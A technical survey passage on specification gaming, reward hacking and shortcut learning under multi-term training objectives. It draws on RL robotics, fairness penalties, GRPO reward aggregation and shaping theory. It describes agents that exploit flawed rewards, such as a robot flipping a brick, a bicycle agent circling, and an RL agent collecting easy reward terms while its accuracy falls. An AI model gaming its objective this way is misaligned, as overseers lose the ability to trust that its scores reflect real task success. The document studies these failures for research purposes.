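# Shortcut learning and specification gaming under multi-term training objectives

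## Composite training objectives and the solutions they leave open

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters to optimise a number computed from its behaviour. They often want several things at once, so they add several measurements together to get that number. The sum is called a composite objective, and each measurement in it is a term. One objective might combine prediction error with a penalty for treating groups unequally, and another might give points for correctness, brevity and tidy formatting. A model can do well on every term, or on their sum, without learning what its designers wanted. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the objective needs better terms or a better way of combining them, while others think that no set of measured terms, however carefully chosen, can determine what a model learns.

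In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, the agent, tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The agent learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added rewards for the intermediate steps: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table. They also added graded rewards that grew as the fingers neared the brick and the brick neared its place.

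While the researchers were designing these terms, the agent learned to flip the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain that the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which is raised when the brick is upside down. They attribute the problem to the task description, not the learning algorithm. They write that a fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

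Popov and colleagues found two more failures with the same kind of reward. In one, the agent grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This second failure differs from the flipped brick, which came from a term that measured the wrong thing. Holding and stacking were both worth rewarding, but the two rewards were combined badly. The team eventually trained an agent that stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. It helped that anyone watching the arm could see a flipped brick, whereas the designers of a model that sorts loan applications have no such visual check.

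### Shortcut learning and specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In RL, it is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists several near-synonyms, including reward gaming and reward overoptimization. The true reward is the outcome designers want, which cannot be fully observed during training. Training optimises a numerical proxy for it.

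The idea of a shortcut comes from work on classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Some of the possible decision rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on new data from the same distribution. This last group includes both the intended rule and the shortcuts, so distinguishing them requires data from a different distribution.

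"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, since the network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

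*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to separate the two failures. Each of its small test environments for RL agents has a reward function, whose output the agent receives, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers want. If the two functions differ, the paper calls this a specification problem. If they are identical, any remaining failure is a robustness problem, which can occur, for example, because the test environment differs from the training environment. Under this division, the flipped brick is a specification problem because the agent was already earning reward for the wrong behavior in training. The star-and-moon network has a robustness problem because its labels were right and it answered correctly until the pictures changed.

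The division does not hold everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning, citing a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. They also count some unfair decisions, such as those of an Amazon hiring tool that inferred applicants' gender from the names of women's colleges. In this broad sense, a shortcut is any rule that does well on the training measure, differs from the intended rule and fails where the two rules give different answers, and much specification gaming fits that description. It still matters when a particular model begins to fail, because that determines where to look for the fault. If a classifier meets a fairness term by relying on a feature that means something else at the next hospital, the fault will show only in that hospital's data. If it meets the term by turning down qualified people, checking who was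 rejected in the training data will reveal the fault.

### Penalties, constraints and fairness terms

For a classifier, the simplest composite objective is

L(θ) = error(θ) + λ · U(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, U for a measure of unfairness between groups, and λ for the weight, a number of at least zero that sets how much unfairness counts. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017) borrowed this form from regularisation, an older technique that adds a penalty for complexity to keep a model from fitting noise.

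The term U usually compares rates of yes-or-no decisions. These rates are hard to optimise because a tiny change in the parameters leaves nearly every decision unchanged, so they provide no useful gradient for training. Designers therefore replace them with a smooth surrogate. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* uses the difference between groups in people's average distance from the decision boundary. A model can reduce this difference while its decisions remain unequal between groups, so the surrogate adds another gap between the measured term and the intended one.

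Large penalty weights can also produce a model nobody would choose. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) adds weighted penalties to a prediction loss, one for each group whose true positive rate (the share of real cases that the model catches) is lower than the comparison group's. With extremely large weights, the loss is minimized by a model that predicts 0 for everybody in the comparison group and 1 for everybody in the groups that the penalties cover. This can be a minimum only because the penalties keep falling after the groups' true positive rates are equal.

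Instead of pricing unfairness, designers can cap it:

minimise error(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest unfairness the designers will accept. Lagrange multipliers connect this constrained form to the weighted one. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) gives each constraint its own multiplier, which acts like a λ, and treats training as a game in which one player picks classifiers and the other adjusts the multipliers. The solution is the point where neither player gains by changing its choice. Training therefore sets the weights. If designers fix them in advance instead, the two forms may no longer be equivalent. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that in non-convex problems fixed weights can reach only the trade-offs between error and constraint that lie on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve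 (the points that a taut string pulled up against the curve from below would touch).

What goes into U depends on what the designers mean by fairness. Take a decision Ŷ, which is 1 for acceptance, an actual outcome Y, which is 1 for a qualified person, and a protected attribute G, a group membership such as sex or race. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of acceptance:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

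Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which compares like with like:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups (equal true positive rates) and that unqualified people also have the same chance in both groups (equal false positive rates). A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the requirement for qualified people.

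Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. First, a decision-maker can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance percentages match. They note that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Second, parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the share of members who are qualified. Equalized odds always permits the perfect predictor, but it also permits rejecting everyone, so it has to be combined with an error term. Hardt and colleagues call both criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group, not on which features the model used.

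### Two hundred applicants

A small calculation shows how much room a composite objective can leave for different solutions. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified in A and 30 in B. The loss is the error rate over all 200 applicants plus λ times the gap between the groups' selection rates, so the second term measures demographic parity without a surrogate.

| Policy | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Error | Gap | Loss |
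|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30λ |
| 30 from each group | 30, all in A | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 45 from each group | 15, all in A | 15, all in B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 60 from each group | 0 | 30, all in B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Reject everyone | 90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

Suppose the policy selects k people from each group, with k anywhere from 30 to 60, and makes as few mistakes as it can. In A it rejects 60 − k qualified people. In B it accepts all 30 qualified people and k − 30 unqualified ones. The total number of mistakes is (60 − k) + (k − 30) = 30, whatever the value of k. Every such policy therefore has an error rate of 30/200 = 0.15 and no selection gap.

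Perfect selection has a loss of 0.30λ, so equal selection beats it when 0.30λ > 0.15, or λ > 0.5. Rejecting everyone also beats perfect selection when λ > 1.5, but it never beats equal selection, at least for a policy that can tell who is qualified.

When λ is 0.5 or higher, 31 equal-selection policies tie for the lowest loss. At k = 30 the policy accepts 60 people, all of them qualified, and rejects half of the qualified people in A. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making one group worse off and nobody better off, and researchers have looked for it in trained networks too. At k = 60 the policy accepts every qualified person, along with 30 unqualified people from B. A lender might find the second policy ruinous, and a qualified applicant rejected from A would object to the first, but both score 0.15 at every value of λ. The value of k therefore depends on factors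 outside the loss, such as where training started, which features were easiest to use, and how much data there was on each group.

Replacing the penalty with a constraint makes it possible to target an intermediate gap, but it does not determine which group bears the mistakes. Between perfect and equal selection, each percentage point removed from the gap adds at least one mistake, so the lowest possible error for a given gap is 0.15 − 0.5 × gap. Because this relationship is linear, no fixed penalty weight λ singles out an intermediate gap. Perfect selection minimizes the loss when λ is below 0.5, equal selection minimizes it when λ is above 0.5, and all points on the line tie when λ is exactly 0.5. A constraint such as "gap of at most 0.10" does give an intermediate solution, with an error of 0.10. However, selecting 60 from A and 50 from B meets this constraint with 20 mistakes, as does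 selecting 40 from A and 30 from B, or any pair in between with the same gap.

Replacing the fairness term with equalized odds has a larger effect. Perfect selection satisfies equalized odds, so its total loss is zero for any λ, and no equal-selection policy can match it. At k = 30, the policy accepts half the qualified people in A and all of them in B. At k = 60, it accepts no unqualified people in A and 30 of the 70 in B. Equal opportunity alone would exclude fewer policies, because k = 60 satisfies it.

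The example is simpler than practice because the policy has exact information about who is qualified and two quite different models have exactly the same loss. With real data, the losses of two such models will seldom be equal, but they may well be close. A difference in the third decimal place, or chance variation in training, can then decide between outcomes that matter a great deal to the applicants.

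### Sums of rewards and the GRPO advantage

In RL for language models, the model receives a prompt x, writes a response y, and gets one or more rewards for it. The reward for the task itself, such as correctness, is the primary reward; rewards for desired properties such as brevity are auxiliary. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, write the common way of combining them as a weighted sum:

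R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)

The weights w serve the same role as λ does for a classifier. An aggregation rule is any function that turns several rewards into one number, and the weighted sum is the simplest.

The tie among the applicants has an exact counterpart here, which Yuan and colleagues call profile aliasing. With equal weights on correctness, format and length, a correct answer with the wrong format and length scores 1, and so does a wrong answer that meets only the format or length criterion. The total doesn't show which criterion was met. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical RL work, describes the same weakness in a reward that added five scores, for correctness, grounded answers, low cost, low redundancy and few invalid actions. Each part was scored independently, so the agent could earn the easy points without the hard one. In the run it describes,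 accuracy began to fall at around step 1,302 while the total reward kept rising.

How a score turns into learning depends on the algorithm. Many of the experiments on combined rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of n responses, each response i gets a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

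that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for reasoning, explains, the group mean takes the place of a critic, a second network that would otherwise have to estimate how much reward to expect.

Suppose the model writes four responses, and correctness, format and brevity are worth 1 point each. One response is correct but long and untidy, for a total of 1. The other three are wrong but short and well formatted, for a total of 2 each. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about −1.73 and the wrong ones get about +0.58. Training therefore pushes the model away from the correct response. If the weights on format and brevity are lowered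 to 0.4 each, the wrong responses total 0.8 and the correct one still totals 1. The correct response now gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58. In a group with only two distinct scores, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead and keeps its direction, so a weight of 0.49 would give the same advantages as 0.4, and a weight of 0.51 would give the same advantages as 1.

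Subtracting the mean cancels any reward that every response in the group earns, because that reward adds the same amount to each score and to the mean. Once all the responses are short, for example, a reward for brevity no longer affects the advantages until a long response appears. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct response when four are correct.

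### Hackable pairs

To say when optimising a proxy *could* go wrong, whatever the algorithm, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how two rewards rank policies. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

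If J₁ is the proxy reward and J₂ the true reward, moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward and decreases the true reward. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in either reward does not count.

Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom only, no reversal is possible. If it earns reward for the attic only, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would rather have the two rooms. Weights matter as much as omissions. Let the robot earn 1 for every room while the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2: the pair is still unhackable. Raise the kitchen's true worth to 3 and it becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together now score 2 against the kitchen's 1 but are worth only 2.5 against its 3. So a proxy need not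 be exact, and yet a modest error in one weight can be enough. (If the robot may also randomise among all its options, the tolerance disappears: Skalse and colleagues prove that, trivial cases aside, every pair is then hackable.)

The definition concerns what could happen, and it is a strict test for a proxy to pass. Others define hacking more narrowly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking occurs when the policy with the best proxy score does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Li, Woo and colleagues consider a combined reward hacked only if *every* policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than some policy with a lower combined score. They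 state explicitly that two policies that both maximise the combined reward but differ in true reward do not by themselves amount to hacking.

In the example of the 200 applicants, this choice determines whether the problem counts as hacking. Suppose λ is 1 and the designers want equal selection rates, but consider rejecting a qualified person twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one. If they assign 2 penalty points to each wrongful rejection and 1 to each wrongful acceptance, selecting 30 from each group incurs 60 points and selecting 60 from each incurs 30, though the loss is 0.15 in both cases. This tie is not a reversal under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but selecting 61 from each group produces one. It makes 32 mistakes, all of them acceptances, for a loss of 0.16 and 32 penalty points, so it is worse than k = 30 by the loss but much better by the designers' standard. The loss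 and the designers' objective are therefore a hackable pair. Under the stricter standard of Li and colleagues, this is not hacking, because k = 60 is both one of the policies with the lowest loss and the one the designers like best. Training could still settle on k = 30 and reject 30 qualified people.

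## The view that a better objective is the remedy

On one view, gaming is evidence of a fault in the objective that designers can find and fix. The training algorithm worked correctly, since it found behaviour that scores well. If nobody wanted that behaviour, then a term is missing, a term measures the wrong thing, or the designers combined the terms badly. The flipped brick fits this account, as does the example of the 200 applicants, where the tie disappeared once equalized odds replaced demographic parity.

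Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) place similar importance on the reward in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of RL for language models. They say the other parts of the training problem follow from the way a model writes text, one token at a time, but the reward function needs much more care because it directly determines which behaviour the model learns. If that is right, repairing the objective should repair the behaviour, and in some theorems and experiments it does.

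### Attributes missing from the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot that can change them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are finite, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that covers J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The model treats the robot as a black box and assumes only that it eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

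Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and that the system uses all the available attention throughout:

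| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy and the utility rise together until the halfway point, then diverge. The last 0.14 increase in the proxy reduces utility by 1.86.

A short argument explains why the omitted attributes fall. Suppose the robot has settled in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free resources, and spending them on an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy. The robot therefore had a better state available, and it can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. (In the example the minimum is zero, because the squares make negative values use up attention as well.)

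Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the minimum is intolerable. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy to the limit brings utility down to u or below, however low u is. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Diminishing returns can be enough to meet it. In one set of conditions, the main requirement is that the utility each attribute adds per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

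No optimisation algorithm avoids this result, but a robot that optimised all four attributes in the example would stop at 20. Within the model, that is good evidence for the view. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) noted doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings, and a complaint that the conditions were hard to interpret. The table also suggests a different remedy, stopping optimisation early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the 2020 paper among works on limiting optimisation power.

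Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell change the set-up in two ways. First, they forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. Any increase in the proxy then also increases utility, but the possible increase may be small. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, for example, the sum of revenue and engagement is already as high as the limit allows.

They also let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. So they also assume that the robot wastes no resources. If the person then puts the attributes to which utility is most sensitive in the proxy, utility is sure to rise as long as the robot moves slowly enough between updates. In the example, utility is seven times as sensitive to an attribute at 1 as to an attribute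 at 7, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy at the start. But the guarantee can end before the robot reaches the best state. If the robot takes resources only from diversity and leaves well-being at 7, the other three attributes become equal at about 4.12, and utility stops rising at about 19.4.

Used together, the two changes reach the best state if the utility is concave and the constraint is convex. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From the same starting point, the first round optimizes revenue and diversity, bringing both to 5 and utility to 18. The second round brings engagement and well-being to 5 and utility to its maximum of 20.

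### Rewards for progress

A term can also be present but badly constructed. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

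The reward for approaching the goal is an example of reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide an agent towards a distant one. The practice matters for language models too, since they usually receive no reward until a response is complete. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and give the agent the following extra reward for moving from s to s′:

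F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the final state has potential zero, or if the path never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent's actions do not affect where it started, so every policy's expected return from a given state changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

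His slides include a small example with γ = 1. Four states stand in a row, with the goal after the last. Each move between neighbouring states costs 1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. A designer who wants to speed up learning might add 3 for every move forward. Alternatively, the designer might give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9, and add the differences. The total rewards from the first state are then:

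| Route | Original reward | With 3 for each forward move | With potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such loops, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Under the simple bonus, each loop earns 3 and costs 2, so an agent does better the longer it puts off reaching the goal. With potentials, a loop earns 3 on the way out and loses 3 on the way back, for no net gain, and the agent still pays 2 for the moves. The last column is always 9 above the original reward. (When γ is below 1, a loop of n steps can have a non-zero sum of its own, (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), but it also delays all later shaping rewards by n steps, and the two effects cancel.)

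Ng and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive number, any other change can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping* traces the positive result to Porteus in 1975 and notes that the converse relies on an assumption about the environment's dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies.

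The formula lets the designer choose a useful potential. Ng and colleagues tried one on a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated roughly how many moves it would take to reach the goal by dividing the distance by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. A square 10 steps away has a potential of −12.5 and a square 9 steps away has −11.25, so moving from the first to the second earns 1.25 and moving back loses it. A potential would also have removed the robot arm's incentive to keep holding its brick. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0.25 for holding, the arm would earn 0.25 when it grasped the brick, earn nothing while it held on, and lose 0.25 when it let go.

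However, this method repairs only the guidance and cannot correct a wrong task reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping rewards has the same effect on a learner's updates as adding the potentials to its initial estimates of each action's value. Shaping of this kind therefore amounts to a better first guess. Designers add an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity, because they want a different best policy, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not help them. They must get the weights right, and rewards that are sound separately can still fail when summed.

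### Labels for the shortcut

In supervised learning, the corresponding repair is to record the shortcut feature and add a term to the objective that discourages its use. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs of birds in which the background is a shortcut. The model predicts a label Y, waterbird or landbird. During training only, it also has an auxiliary label V for the background, water or land.

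Makar and colleagues assume that bird and background both affect the picture, and that the two are correlated without either causing the other, perhaps because of where people took the photographs. They also assume that some part of the picture carries all the information about the bird and does not depend on the background, and that every combination of bird and background occurs in training. They allow the backgrounds that go with each bird to change later, but not the overall share of each bird. They want a predictor with the same expected loss under all such changes.

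They begin by giving each training example a weight of its own:

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

Suppose half the pictures show water, and the bird matches the background in 90 per cent of cases. Waterbirds on water then make up 45 per cent of the data and waterbirds on land 5 per cent. Each picture of a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and each picture of a waterbird on land gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. After weighting, each of the four combinations of bird and background counts for a quarter of the data, and the background no longer predicts the bird.

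They then add a penalty to the weighted prediction error:

L = Σ uᵢ · error(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · MMD²

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the model's internal representations differ between pictures with water and pictures with land, using the same example weights, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the raw data, even a model that used only the bird would have different representations for the two backgrounds, because different birds appear on them. An unweighted penalty would therefore discourage the intended rule, much as demographic parity discourages perfect selection when the groups differ. The weighting removes that conflict. Weighting alone could remove the shortcut if data were unlimited, but with limited data the few heavily weighted examples make the results unstable.

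Makar and colleagues prove that the penalty also limits the harm from a changed correlation. If MMD is at most τ on the balanced data, under some technical conditions the expected loss on any of the shifted distributions exceeds the balanced loss by less than 2τ. They tested the method on pictures of gulls and warblers pasted onto water and land backgrounds, with the 90 per cent match described above. It outperformed the alternatives, most clearly when the correlation in the test pictures differed greatly from the one in training. The method also did better when the training pictures had no such correlation, because the penalty excludes irrelevant features that a model might otherwise fit by chance.

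A more realistic test used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. The researchers removed healthy women from the training set until 90 per cent of the women had pneumonia and 90 per cent of the men did not. They tested the models on data with the same correlation and on data where half of each sex had pneumonia. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

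| Training method | Same correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Example weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Unweighted penalty (demographic parity) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis (equalized odds) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Example weights and weighted penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method did best once sex stopped predicting pneumonia, and it lost almost no performance while the correlation held. The scores are averages over only five runs, and the standard network's 0.62 has a standard error of 0.066, so the size of the full method's lead over it is uncertain. The full method also still relied partly on sex. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.75, whereas a model that ignored sex should have about the same AUROC in both columns.

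### Naming and measuring what matters

Makar and colleagues acknowledge that someone must know the shortcut before training. Zheng and Makar relax this requirement in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* by starting with many auxiliary labels and using statistical tests to select the relevant ones. For a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal images, the labels might include camera quality and the patient's sex and sugar intake. The tests keep a label only if it is related to the diagnosis given the other labels, and to the image given the diagnosis and the other labels. Sugar intake fails the second condition if it affects the retina only through the disease. Designers no longer have to identify the shortcut themselves, but someone must still have recorded it. A penalty on recorded features may also let a model switch to an unrecorded one.

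Economists have long studied the same difficulty in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. The ideal contract would cover every contingency, but real contracts are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete. People manage because institutions and shared norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could draw on those institutions and norms as people do.

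Someone who favours repairing the objective can reply that it need not be complete from the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend treating reward design as a continuing process in which people correct the proxy as conditions change. Their guarantee, however, requires the person to choose the most sensitive attributes at every update, which means knowing the current sensitivity of all L attributes, including those outside the proxy. In the recommendation example, the designers left out well-being largely because it was hard to measure, but they would have to notice how far it had fallen to know when to put it back.

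## The view that measured terms cannot decide what is learned

Designers usually repair an objective by adding another measurement to it. On the opposing view, this cannot settle what a model learns, because many different solutions do equally well on any list of terms that designers could realistically write. Which solution the model learns then depends on factors outside the objective, such as the data, the architecture, the optimiser or the random seed.

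In the pictures of stars and moons, a network that goes by shape and a network that goes by position give the same answer to every training picture. Any term computed from those answers, whether it measures error, fairness or consistency, therefore has the same value for both networks, and so does any weighted sum of such terms. To separate the two rules, designers need pictures in which shape and position point to different answers, or a term computed from something other than the answers, such as the network's internal representations.

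Geirhos and colleagues argue that real datasets are full of opportunities for shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can label them correctly by detecting grass, but this fails when a cow is on a beach. They also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. They argue that more data does not necessarily help, because very large datasets also have systematic biases.

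Proponents of this view conclude that a model's built-in assumptions, including its architecture, must help determine what it learns. The network that sorted stars and moons by position was fully connected, so it could treat each part of the picture differently. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional architecture, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, would have prevented this shortcut, even with the same objective and data.

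### Two loan scenarios with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved a limit on fairness terms that use equalized odds or any other "oblivious" criterion. These criteria cannot distinguish between two situations in which the outcome, the group and the score have the same joint distribution but different causes.

In the first situation, a lender has each applicant's financial record, which reflects whether the person is likely to repay and is otherwise unrelated to their group. Repayment rates differ between groups, and a feature such as the language spoken at home reveals the group. The most accurate score combines the record with the language, so it rates people with the same record differently because of their group. In the second situation, incomes differ between groups and repayment depends only on income. The most accurate score is income, which does not seem directly discriminatory.

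To make the statistics match, Hardt and colleagues write the group G and the outcome Y as +1 or −1, with half the applicants in each group. In the first situation,

P(Y = y | G = g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2gy)), record X = Y + noise, best score S = G + X

where the noise follows a standard normal distribution. Given the group g, the record is centred on +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2g)) and on −1 otherwise, so the score is centred on g + 1 or g − 1 with those same probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the chance of outcome y given group and record is proportional to e^(gy) · e^(xy), which means that

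P(Y = y | G = g, X = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2y(g + x)))

Only the sum g + x matters. In the second situation, income has the same distribution within each group as S, and repayment depends on income through the same formula. The outcome, group and best score then have the same joint distribution in both situations.

Suppose an applicant from group +1 has a score of 1.5 and an applicant from group −1 has a score of −0.5. In both situations, the applicant from group +1 repays with a probability of about 0.95 and the other with a probability of about 0.27. In the first situation, the applicants have identical records, 0.5 each, and differ only in group. In the second, they have different incomes. An auditor who has only outcomes, groups and scores cannot tell which situation applies.

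A lender who enforces equalized odds would use S − G in both situations. In the first, subtracting G removes the group from the score and leaves the record. In the second, it makes the score depend on the group, so two people with an income of 1 get corrected scores of 0 and 2. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". It might be defensible, but it is a very different policy from ignoring the group, and both policies satisfy the fairness term equally well.

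Even the features would not show which causal account is correct unless we knew what they meant. If a dataset has columns for language, record and income, and income always equals the sum of the other two, both accounts fit it. Hardt and colleagues therefore warn against treating success on any such measure as a conclusive "proof of fairness". They do not treat failure as proof of unfairness either, and regard both results as reasons to investigate further.

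The result applies to terms computed from outcome, score and group. A designer can avoid this limitation by making causal assumptions, as Makar and colleagues did for the bird photographs. A better objective is therefore possible, but it depends on knowledge that does not come from the measurements.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Hardt and colleagues built their scenarios to match. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same kind of ambiguity in working systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They worry that these models may behave differently outside that distribution.

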